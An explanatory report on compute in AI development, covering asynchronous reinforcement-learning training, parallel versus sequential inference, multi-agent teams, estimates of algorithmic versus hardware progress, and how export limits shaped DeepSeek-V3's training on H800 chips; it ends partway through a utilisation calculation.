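*DORA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Chinese company Meituan, reports that generation takes 50–80% of each round. The longest 1% of attempts are more than ten times the median length.

Suppose 64 chips generate 1,024 attempts, 16 per chip, at 50 tokens per second per attempt. All but ten attempts are 3,000 tokens long and take one minute. The other ten, each on a different chip, are 30,000 tokens long and take ten minutes.

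| Time | Attempts still running | Chips working |
|---|---|---|
| First minute | 1,024 | 64 |
| Next nine minutes | 10 | 10 |

If the update has to wait for every attempt, the chips are idle 76% of the time. The ten chips that keep working each generate one attempt instead of 16, so the cluster uses only 11% of its capacity. More chips would hardly help, because the long attempts would still take about ten minutes.

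Discarding the long attempts would save nine minutes, but Hu and colleagues argue that these contain the reasoning the model most needs to learn from. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a similar problem with restarting interrupted attempts from scratch. Short attempts are more likely to finish before an interruption, so the model learns to give shorter answers. DeepSeek's system instead saves each token as the model writes it, so an interrupted attempt can resume where it stopped.

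### Training while generation continues

In asynchronous training, a chip that finishes an attempt starts another immediately, and the trainer updates the model whenever enough attempts are ready. If the 64 chips in the example were always full, they would generate 1,024 attempts' worth of text in about 1.1 minutes instead of ten. For this kind of training, Khatri and colleagues used 64 NVIDIA GB200s to generate attempts and 16 to train the model.

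The drawback is staleness. The trainer may update the model several times while a long attempt is running, so the attempt partly reflects what an older version would do. The trainer corrects for this by weighting each token by its probability under the current model divided by its probability when it was written. A token whose probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.3 gets a weight of 1.5. The trainer usually caps the weights so that a few tokens can't dominate the update, but the cap leaves some of the error uncorrected. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) notes that longer delays make training less efficient. Some of the delay is avoidable. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the time spent writing an attempt from the time the finished attempt waits in a queue for the trainer.

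Systems also differ in what they do with unfinished attempts when new weights arrive. PipelineRL, the method Khatri and colleagues chose, continues them with the new weights. Its final score was similar to or slightly higher than that of a method that alternated between generation and training, and it got there faster. It worked equally well whether attempts could be up to four or up to eight updates old.

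DORA instead finishes each attempt with the weights it started with, so the cluster runs several versions of the model at once. Hu and colleagues tested it on a 32-billion-parameter model with NVIDIA H800s. The speeds in the second column follow from their reported speedups:

| GPUs | Waiting for all attempts (tokens/s) | DORA (tokens/s) | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | about 14,100 | 23,327 | 1.65 |
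| 128 | about 16,100 | 34,135 | 2.12 |

Doubling the number of GPUs made DORA 46% faster but the waiting system only 14% faster. Meituan also used DORA on 4,096 accelerators to train a mixture-of-experts model with about 560 billion parameters. Generation was 3.6 times faster on maths and up to 6.2 times faster on agent tasks than with the company's tuned synchronous system. The whole round speeds up less. If generation took 80% of the round and nothing else changed, generating 6.2 times faster would make the round about three times faster.

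In a test of 100 updates, DORA's scores stayed close to those of synchronous training, while a method that resumed attempts under new weights ended lower. This seems to conflict with PipelineRL's good results, since PipelineRL also changes weights partway through an attempt. Khatri and colleagues trained for thousands of updates, but Hu and colleagues compared more kinds of systems on the same hardware. Neither result settles which approach produces better models.

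### ScaleRL and its successors

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours comparing training methods and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They described progress with an S-shaped curve:

score = starting score + (ceiling − starting score) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

C is the compute used so far, M is the compute needed to reach half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. The longest run trained an 8-billion-parameter model for 100,000 GPU-hours, or 52 days on 80 GPUs. A curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the second half.

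| Set-up | Compute for half the gain (GPU-hours) | Ceiling (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 768 attempts per update, 14,000 tokens each at most | 2,542 | 61.0 |
| 2,048 attempts per update | 10,909 | 64.5 |
| 32,000 tokens at most | 11,272 | 64.5 |

Larger batches add work that can run in parallel, while longer attempts add steps that must run in order. In these experiments, each change raised the performance ceiling by about 3.5 points, with an error margin of about 2, but more than quadrupled the compute needed to get halfway to that ceiling.

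Li and colleagues tested how far the batch could grow on a fixed number of GPUs. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model until it scored 77% on maths contest problems:

| Attempts per update | Updates | Total attempts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

Increasing the batch size up to 8,192 attempts cut the time by 29% because larger batches made better use of the generating chips. Beyond that size, the model needed 60% more attempts in total. A developer with more GPUs might still prefer the largest batch, since it needs only 6 sequential updates instead of 15. Pretraining has the same tradeoff above its critical batch size. These counts are approximate because the team tested the model only at intervals.

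Predictions from small runs are still uncertain. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares ScaleRL's curve with a simpler one, in which the score rises by a fixed amount each time compute doubles. Both curves predicted maths results well at up to about twice the compute used to fit them, but were less accurate for coding and planning.

### Many attempts or one long chain of reasoning

A user of a finished model can also spend compute on many attempts at a question or on one longer chain of reasoning. At 50 tokens per second, a chain of a million tokens takes 5.6 hours, while ten chains of 100,000 tokens take 33 minutes if they run side by side. If each short attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, at least one of the ten succeeds 65% of the time. But the user still has to identify a correct answer, which automatic tests can often do for code. For a maths problem, the user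 can take the most common answer, but this fails if the model makes the same mistake more often than it gets the problem right.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compared one long attempt with ten attempts, each a tenth as long, using six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Most of the researchers were from the UK AI Security Institute. The table gives the average success rate at the largest budget, and the last column gives the total number of tokens above which ten attempts did better.

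| Test | Total tokens (millions) | One attempt (%) | Ten attempts (%) | Ten better above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medicine) | 10 | 50.1 | 78.4 | 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 5 | 41.7 | 60.6 | 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (computer tasks) | 10 | 65.7 | 72.0 | 5–10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 30 | 67.3 | 70.1 | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 10 | 62.5 | 65.3 | 9–10 million |

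The ten attempts counted as a success if any one was correct, so the results assume that the user can recognise a correct answer. On the last three tests, the models used tools over many steps, and when the budget was smaller, splitting it left each attempt too short to finish. Newer models also gained less from extra attempts. On FrontierMath, the three newest models did better with one long attempt, though the test had only 12 problems.

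The point where longer attempts stop helping also varies by test. Raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on FrontierMath, but raising it from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points on SWE-Bench Pro. HealthBench scores barely rose beyond 16,000 tokens. On these three tests, most failed runs ended because the model kept repeating essentially the same answer, not because it ran out of tokens.

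For shorter maths problems, parallel attempts can work better than sequential ones, even without a checker. *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that a majority vote over parallel attempts beat sequential retries for three models on AIME 2025, a maths contest. The best number of attempts varies by question, according to *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking* (2026), so using the same number for every question wastes compute.

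### Teams of agents

Agents are models that work through a task in many steps, often with tools. A team of agents can share a task and exchange messages, but this takes more compute than a single attempt. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) reviewed nine studies to see whether teams did better because of the messages or only because of the extra compute. In 53 of the 123 comparisons where a team beat a single attempt, the team had no advantage once the single model could also make several attempts.

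In one of these studies, a single attempt averaged 67.0%, a debate between five agents 71.5%, and a majority vote over five separate attempts 74.7%. The debate also used far more tokens than the vote, because each agent read the other four answers before writing a second one. By Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's formula, if the answer makes up 80% of the tokens in an attempt and the question makes up the rest, such a debate uses as many tokens as 26 separate attempts.

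Teams of agents are more useful when the task can be divided. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) compared 260 set-ups with equal compute. Teams did up to 9.2% better than a single agent at web navigation, where agents could explore different pages, but 39–70% worse at planning tasks whose steps depended on each other. Adding agents also tended to reduce performance on tasks where a single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time.

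Dividing information among agents can reduce performance even more. In *Silo-Bench* (2026), each agent saw only part of the information. Teams of two performed 15–49% worse than a single agent that saw everything, and teams of 50 performed 80–100% worse on the harder tasks. This comparison is demanding because teams are most useful when one agent can't read all the material. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compares such teams to computer clusters, which also lose time communicating and waiting for the slowest member. Newer models may coordinate better, but they can't remove the dependencies between steps.

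### Which work needs a fast network?

The chips that update the model need fast links, as in pretraining, and so do the chips that share one copy of a large model during generation. Meituan, for example, spread the experts of one model over 128 accelerators. Techniques such as DeepSeek's overlapped expert communication help hide the delay.

Separate copies of the model need much less. They receive problems and new weights, and return attempts, which are small files of text and probabilities. The weights are the largest transfer. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, calculated the link speed that would keep GPUs busy 90% of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model and 50 seconds of work between transfers:

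| Transfer | Data (GB) | Link speed (gigabits per second) |
|---|---|---|
| All weights, trainer to generators | 14 | 20 |
| Changed weights only | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| All changes, between trainers | 30.5 | 44 |
| Changes large enough to matter | 1.77 | 2.6 |

Even 20 gigabits per second is a twentieth of the link speed of each GPU that trained Llama 3. The last two rows assume that trainers exchange their changes only once every eight updates. If they exchanged full gradients after every update, they would send eight times as much data.

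Sending only the changed weights works because reinforcement learning uses very small updates. The trainer keeps weights at 32 bits, but the generators use a 16-bit copy that can't represent a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. A weight of 0.02 must change by about 0.00008 before its 16-bit copy changes. A typical update changes it by 0.000003, so this takes about 26 updates in the same direction. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of the 16-bit weights did not change in a given update. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) also reports up to about 100 times less traffic, with no effect on training in a run of 500 updates.

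Generators can therefore be far from the trainer. In an earlier run spread across distant sites, sending all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model took 14 minutes per round on average. An update a hundredth of that size would take about eight seconds to send. Slower chips can also contribute if training is asynchronous, because they just return fewer attempts, though their longest attempts will be more out of date when they arrive. Agent training also needs many ordinary computers to run sandboxes, which are isolated environments where agents can run code. DeepSeek runs hundreds of thousands of sandboxes at once.

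Parallel attempts at a user's question can run on separate copies of the model. The copies need no fast link between them, so they can run on hardware in different places. A single long chain of reasoning runs on only one copy, so it finishes sooner only if that copy's chips produce each token faster, which depends on their memory bandwidth and the links between them.

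## How much progress comes from hardware and how much from algorithms?

A developer can get a better model by using more compute or by using a method that gets better results from the same compute. Researchers compare the two with the compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method would need to match the new one. If the old method needs 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP to reach a certain error and the new one needs 10²⁰, the gain is 3.

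Effective compute is actual compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) estimated that the effective compute of the largest AI experiments grew 7.5 million-fold between 2012 and 2018. This is the product of the 300,000-fold growth in compute from OpenAI's earlier analysis and a 25-fold algorithmic gain. Because the two factors multiply, researchers usually divide the credit by counting doublings. Compute doubled about 18 times and algorithmic efficiency doubled fewer than five times, so by this count algorithms contributed about a fifth of the progress.

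The other four fifths is growth in compute, most of which came from using more chips and not from better ones.

### The first estimates

Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known image networks and counted the FLOP each one needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. A network could save compute by needing fewer passes through the data or less arithmetic per pass:

| Network | Year | Gain from fewer passes | Gain from less arithmetic per pass | Total gain |
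|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 2014 | 11 | 0.38 | 4.3 |
| MobileNet | 2017 | 8.2 | 1.35 | 11 |
| ShuffleNet | 2017 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 21 |
| EfficientNet-b0 | 2019 | 22 | 2.0 | 44 |

The 44-fold gain took seven years. Moore's law, the historical trend in chip improvement, would have given an 11-fold gain over the same period. According to OpenAI, the transformer beat a 2014 recurrent system at translation three years later, using 61 times less compute.

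These figures depend on details of the comparison. The 44-fold gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's designers had stopped training after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, when it had almost reached its final accuracy. The choice of target accuracy matters even more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that the compute needed to classify 60% of ImageNet photographs correctly halved every 7.7 months, while the compute needed for 88% halved every three weeks.

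*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used published results instead of retraining models. It fitted a formula to results for 231 models from 2012 to 2023. In the formula, error falls as the model and its training data grow, and each year of algorithmic progress has the same effect as enlarging both by a fixed percentage. The compute needed for a given error halved about every eight months, with a 90% confidence interval of 2 to 22 months. Extrapolating this rate from 2014 to 2023 gives a 22,000-fold reduction in the compute needed.

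Actual compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, which is 20 doublings, compared with 14 for algorithms. In a second calculation, which compared pairs of models, more compute accounted for 60–95% of the improvement. Ho and colleagues warned that their data did not directly show a gain as large as 22,000-fold, and that some methods might help large models more than small ones.

Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, also criticizes the formula for assuming that all developers in a given year have equally good algorithms. Their algorithms differ, and a developer may choose how much data to use after seeing how well its algorithms work. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the formula attributes too little of the improvement to data and too much to the passage of time. In controlled experiments, the exponent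 for how fast error falls with more data is about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Their estimated rate of progress is inversely proportional to this exponent, so Whitfill's first guess was that the rate is about nine times too high.

The bias could also make progress look too slow, if developers with the best algorithms also have the most data. In Whitfill's simulations, true progress of 45% a year appeared as 16.5% when the bias ran in this direction and 93% when it ran in the other. A ninefold correction to the whole rate also seems too large, because it would lengthen the halving time to six years and leave only about a threefold gain between 2014 and 2023, less than direct comparisons of old and new models have found.

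### Taking a modern transformer apart

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, looked for the 22,000-fold gain by experiment. They ran ablations, which means changing one component of a model back to an older version and measuring how much more compute it then needs. The test model was a transformer with 3.6 million parameters:

| Newer component | Compute-equivalent gain |
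|---|---|
| Normalising the numbers before each step instead of after it | 1.87 |
| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary position codes instead of the 2017 kind | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU as the nonlinear function | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | less than 1.05 |

Gains measured one at a time overstate the total. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed the main changes since 2017 together, the modern transformer was only 1.33 times as efficient as the old-style one, although the separate results predicted 3.55 times. For the whole path from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the separate results predicted a 21.7-fold gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. An old component can fit badly with new ones, so swapping it in alone can make it look worse than it was. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might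 run worse than it did in the original.

They then included estimates from other papers, which were factors of 2 for mixture of experts, 3 for better data and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. The product is 7.9 × 2 × 3 × 1.6, or about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

### Why the transformer's advantage grows

The ablations used very little compute. To see what happens with more, the team trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes, up to 29 million parameters. From each error they subtracted 1.9, their estimate of the part that no model can remove because text is partly unpredictable. What remains is the reducible loss, and for the best models at each level of compute C it closely followed these curves:

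LSTM: 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

transformer with 2017-style components: 74.9 × C^(−0.089)

modern transformer: 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The two transformers improve at almost the same rate, so the changes since 2017 help about equally at any scale. The LSTM improves more slowly. To find what this does to the gain, suppose the old method's reducible loss is aC^(−α) and the new one's is bC^(−β). The new method matches the old one with some smaller amount of compute, C′:

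bC′^(−β) = aC^(−α)

C′ = (b/a)^(1/β) × C^(α/β)

gain = C/C′ = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If α and β are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger, the gain grows with compute, and the new method is a scale-dependent improvement. For the LSTM and the modern transformer, the exponent 1 − α/β is about 0.28, so a hundred times more compute makes the gain 3.6 times larger:

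| LSTM compute (FLOP) | Transformer compute for the same loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1.4 × 10¹⁵ | 7 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.9 × 10¹⁶ | 26 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 94 |
| 10²² | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 340 |

Gundlach and colleagues report larger totals, apparently because they start from the transformer's compute. They take 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023, and calculate how much compute an LSTM would need to match a transformer trained with that much. That amount is much further along the LSTM's curve, where the gap is wider. The gain is then (a/b)^(1/α) × C′^(β/α − 1), where C′ is the transformer's compute.

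A second scale-dependent change was how developers divide compute between parameters and training text. A 2020 rule by Jared Kaplan and colleagues put most extra compute into larger models. For 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, it gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens. The 2022 Chinchilla rule, named after a DeepMind model, increases parameters and tokens at the same rate, commonly with about 20 tokens per parameter. By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the gain from switching to the Chinchilla rule is 1.2× at 10²⁰ FLOP, 3.4× at 10²² and about 18× at 10²⁴.

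Here is the full account for 2023:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to a transformer sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7 | 16% |
| All others, including mixture of experts | 2.6 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the gain, measured in doublings. The total gain averages 2.1-fold a year from 2012 to 2023, but the total is 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000-fold gain it was meant to explain. For a developer with only 10¹⁶ FLOP, the gain could be as little as 20-fold. Moore's law gives a 32-fold improvement over a decade, so at that scale hardware may have improved more than algorithms.

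### The rate depends on the reference method

Suppose a company builds mixture-of-experts transformers every year with the same algorithms and only increases the compute. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its algorithmic efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, because more compute widens the transformer's lead. Both measurements are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary transformers, where the efficiency advantage stays at a factor of 2, shows that the company has discovered nothing new.

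With the compute of the smallest experiments, replacing LSTMs with transformers would have given less than a tenfold gain. Without transformers, the extra compute of the following years would have improved models more slowly. The larger gain came from having both, so any rule for dividing the credit between hardware and algorithms is partly arbitrary.

Forecasts often multiply compute by an algorithmic gain, treating the two as interchangeable. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that this is valid only if the algorithmic gain is the same at every scale, and calls for efficiency estimates at several scales to test that assumption.

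### How reliable is the extrapolation?

The largest transformer in these experiments, trained on 40 tokens per parameter, took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP to train. The 2023 figure is 65,000 times higher, and extrapolating that far greatly magnifies small errors in the exponents. When Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the difference between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25%, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The two scale-dependent changes still made up most of the total in every case, so the conclusion that a few scale-dependent changes dominate is more secure than the figure of 3,360.

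The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because the team had years of published advice on scaling transformers and very little on scaling LSTMs. The team tuned the learning rate for each kind of network but acknowledges that better settings might narrow the gap. Danieli and colleagues' parallel LSTM, which had about 7 billion parameters and several components from Mamba, predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size. That result would be very surprising if LSTMs in general fell hundreds of times behind transformers at that scale. The measured gap probably comes from how the older LSTM was built and trained rather than from recurrence itself.

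The experiments may also have understated the gap because the training texts were only 128 tokens long, too short for the transformer's direct links between distant words to matter much. In addition, the gain from mixture of experts may grow with scale instead of staying at 2. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that found this, one with a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP and one with a gain of 20 at 10²⁰ FLOP. Either gain would raise the scale-dependent share above 88%.

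At 2017 levels of compute, the extrapolated gain from LSTMs to transformers is 77-fold. OpenAI found a similar 61-fold gain for translation, though the translation figures came from different tasks and relied partly on estimates of chip speed.

### How much comes from better data?

Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and earlier estimates can't separate better data from better algorithms. Ho and colleagues, for example, counted anything that reduced the compute needed to reach a given error as algorithmic progress. Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that most of what people call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered, rewritten and synthetic text aimed at the tasks they care about. Millidge accepts that algorithms have recently begun to contribute more, and gives Muon and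 reinforcement learning as examples.

*Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Coming from Data* (Patel and Han, 2026) is the most direct test. Patel and Han combined public model designs from 2019 to 2025 with public text collections from the same years, and trained the resulting models with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest design was GPT-2 and the newest was OLMo-2. The oldest text collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to, while the newest held pages that a trained classifier had picked from the whole web as useful. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, better data gave a gain of 12.0 and better model designs gave a gain of 3.7.

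Measured in doublings, data contributed about two thirds of the efficiency gain. Multiplying the separate gains from models and data gives a factor of 44, but the gains again overlapped. The newest model on the newest data was only about 15 times as efficient as the oldest model on the oldest data, a gain of 1.57 times a year.

Patel and Han doubt that data matters as much for the largest models. Low-quality text does more harm to a small model because it has little capacity. A large model can absorb more text, and strict filtering may leave so little that developers have to repeat it. The benchmarks also favour some kinds of data. Models trained on The Pile, a collection rich in code, patents and scientific papers, did worse than those trained on the older Reddit-based text, probably because the test questions were in ordinary English.

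Data can also carry over the benefits of earlier compute. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the original model's performance and took 3% of the compute to train. That looks like a more than 30-fold gain in training efficiency, but the 3% leaves out the compute that trained the original. A developer without access to a larger model couldn't achieve the same gain.

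### How fast is progress now?

Recent models take more than one kind of training, and developers seldom publish how much compute each part used. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one capability score per model. They assumed that the score rises by a fixed amount, k, each time the natural logarithm of training compute rises by one:

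score = k × ln(compute) + b

Better algorithms or data raise b, which rose by 0.297 a year among leading models. The average k across three families of Llama models was 0.168, so the compute needed for a given score fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. But k varied between the families, so the factor is 4 using Llama 2 alone and 20 using Llama 3.1 alone. The full range of estimates runs from 1 to 50. The method also treats k as constant, so it excludes improvements whose benefit depends on scale.

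Epoch AI's newsletter puts current progress at about 10 times a year, including the later stages of training, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. This is a personal best guess by an author who also worked on Ho and colleagues' 2024 study. The published estimates measure different things:

| Source | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | 2019–2025, at 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 | 1.49–1.65 |
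| Gundlach and colleagues | 2012–2023, at the compute of notable models | 2.1 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023, many scales | about 3 | 1.5–64 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Leading models up to 2025 | 6 | 1–50 |
| Epoch AI | Current models, all training | 10 | 2–50 |

The narrow ranges in the first two rows don't mean those estimates are more certain. Patel and Han's range reflects only statistical noise, and Gundlach and colleagues' range reflects only the 25% change in exponents. The range for Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues comes from a later recalculation by Epoch AI.

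Some of the disagreement comes from scale. Estimates at a fixed, small amount of compute are the lowest, which is expected if many improvements help large models more. Newer estimates also include some of the gains from reasoning models. But a rate of 10 times a year would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. As Epoch AI points out, the two models' algorithms don't look different enough to account for that, so data and scale dependence would have to explain much of the gain.

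Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If algorithms and data improve twofold a year, they account for 30% of the doublings in effective compute. That share rises to 59% if they improve tenfold a year and 71% if they improve fiftyfold. Current evidence is therefore not enough to tell whether training compute or algorithms and data contribute more.

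Prices are an even less reliable guide to algorithmic progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites prices for a given level of performance falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but these falls also reflect cheaper hardware, companies' pricing decisions and smaller models that are cheap to run.

### Algorithms that save time but no FLOP

Compute-equivalent gain usually counts FLOP, so it misses much of the benefit of fitting algorithms to chips. FlashAttention, for example, saves time but slightly increases the FLOP count. In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) trained a 110-million-parameter model with and without it. FlashAttention cut the training time from 484 to 320 minutes, but its compute-equivalent gain was 1.00, meaning no improvement.

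Pipeline and tensor parallelism don't reduce the arithmetic either, so these accounts count their benefit as growth in compute. They also count the transformer's gain in learning per FLOP but not its ability to keep GPUs busy during training. Patel and Han argue that the main contribution of research on models has been to make larger amounts of compute usable. If they are right, these accounts understate how much algorithms contributed to the growth in compute.

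### Does finding better algorithms take large clusters?

Developers could still make progress without more compute if they could discover good algorithms in small experiments. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computing resources used to develop 36 innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Half of them would have been possible even if each project had been limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

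This result counts innovations without weighting them by their effect, and Gundlach and colleagues found that a few innovations produced most of the gain. The half that small projects could not have found could therefore matter much more than the half they could have. But the most valuable change in their account, the transformer, also took little compute to test. The original model needed only eight GPUs, all much slower than H100s, and its designers could see that it was better long before anyone had the compute to get a gain of hundreds of times from it.

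Other methods look bad in small tests. Sanderson and colleagues compared several of these methods in models of two sizes. Multi-query attention saves memory by having all heads share one set of keys and values. In sparse attention, each token attends to only some of the earlier tokens.

| Method | Gain at 50 million parameters | Gain at 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
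| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Rotary position codes | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary codes, layer normalisation and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two methods caused almost no loss in the larger model, but a researcher who tested only the smaller one would have rejected them. Sanderson and colleagues call the methods in the last three rows compute-independent, but their gains shrank as the model grew, and the combined gain fell by almost half. The experiment used only two model sizes and a fixed number of updates, so it can't show where either trend ends. Some of the figures also conflict. Sparse attention reached a lower error than the baseline in the larger model, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition.

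Small experiments can also mislead researchers about how to scale. Later studies traced the errors in Kaplan's rule partly to the small models behind it, and its inefficiency became clear only in larger runs. Forethought argues that big experiments make scale-dependent methods easier to find. A new method usually has to beat an old one that researchers have tuned for years. Poor settings can hide a 1.2x gain, but a method with a 100x gain will beat the old one even in a clumsy first version.

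Small experiments can therefore produce promising methods, but large ones are often needed to tell which are worth using. The compute used to develop the more demanding innovations in Barnett's list doubled every year. The compute used in the largest training runs grew faster, roughly fivefold a year, so developing a new method has taken a shrinking share of the compute that leading developers use.

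## Can weaker or scattered chips be made to match a leading cluster?

US export rules prevent Chinese developers from freely buying the best accelerators, but some of their models have come close to the leading American ones. DeepSeek wrote software to suit slower chips, and Huawei has joined hundreds of its own weaker chips into single systems. Researchers in several countries are also testing whether distant clusters can train one model together. Each of these approaches reduces speed, uses more power or lowers model quality.

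### The export limit on bandwidth

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. The rule multiplied a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it processed. Exporters needed a licence if the result was at least 4,800 and the chip could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips. NVIDIA's A100 met both conditions, with a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992 and 600 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth.

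A chip with slow links is still useful on its own but harder to use in a large training run. NVIDIA could therefore keep selling fast chips to China by slowing their links. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes the H800 as an H100 with its NVLink bandwidth cut from 900 to 400 GB/s and slower 64-bit arithmetic, which neural networks hardly use. Its 16-bit speed was still 989 trillion FLOP/s, which gives a score of 15,824, more than three times the threshold.

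BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the bandwidth condition. The new rule used the speed score, now called total processing performance, and that score divided by the chip's area. The H800 now needed a licence. NVIDIA then designed the H20, which performs only 148 trillion FLOP/s at 16 bits but has the full 900 GB/s of NVLink and more memory bandwidth than an H100. It is poor for training but good for generating text, where memory bandwidth is usually the bottleneck.

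### How DeepSeek-V3 was designed around the H800

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which each token uses 37 billion. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek describe how the chip's slow links influenced both the model and the training software.

The cut in bandwidth hurts tensor parallelism most. In the earlier Llama 3 example, the exchange in each layer takes 4 milliseconds over an H100's links. It would take 12 milliseconds on an H800, whose links reach only about 160 GB/s in each direction. The layer's arithmetic takes 20 milliseconds. DeepSeek avoided tensor parallelism during training. It could do so only because its engineers reduced the model's memory use in other ways, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

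The team relied on pipeline and expert parallelism instead. Its pipeline schedule, DualPipe, feeds microbatches in from both ends and pairs the forward pass of one with the backward pass of another. While tokens from one microbatch travel to their experts, the chip does calculations for the other. This hides most of the communication delay, but up to 20 of the H800's 132 processor blocks had to handle communication instead of arithmetic. DualPipe also keeps two copies of the parameters in memory, though *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) notes that later work removed the need for the second copy.

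DeepSeek also changed which experts a token may use. Each token goes to 8 of 256 experts, which are spread over eight machines with 32 experts on each. Links between machines have about a quarter of the usable bandwidth of the links within one. If several of a token's experts are on the same machine, the token can cross the slow network once, and NVLink can pass copies to the other chips. The time on the slow network therefore depends on how many machines the token visits:

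| Where the eight experts are | Transfers on the slow network |
|---|---|
| On eight different machines | 8 |
| Chosen at random (average) | 5.3 |
| DeepSeek's limit | 4 at most |

The limit halves the worst-case traffic and saves about a quarter of the traffic compared with choosing experts at random. But the router sometimes has to skip an expert it would otherwise have chosen.

To keep routing even, DeepSeek adds a small number to each expert's score when selecting experts. After each update, the software lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. Earlier systems added a penalty for imbalance to the training error, which could make the model worse.

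Finally, DeepSeek did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and sent tokens to the experts in the same format, which halved that part of the traffic. In tests on models with 16 and 230 billion parameters, this raised the error by less than 0.25% relative to 16-bit training. The H800's matrix circuits keep too few digits when they add up 8-bit products, so the software had to move partial sums to other circuits, which took extra time.

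### How well did it work?

Zhao and colleagues put V3's training compute at about 250 billion FLOP per token. For 14.8 trillion tokens, that makes 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The technical report gives 2.664 million GPU-hours for pretraining, so utilisation was:

3.7 × 10²⁴ / (2.664 × 10⁶ × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹²) ≈ 39%

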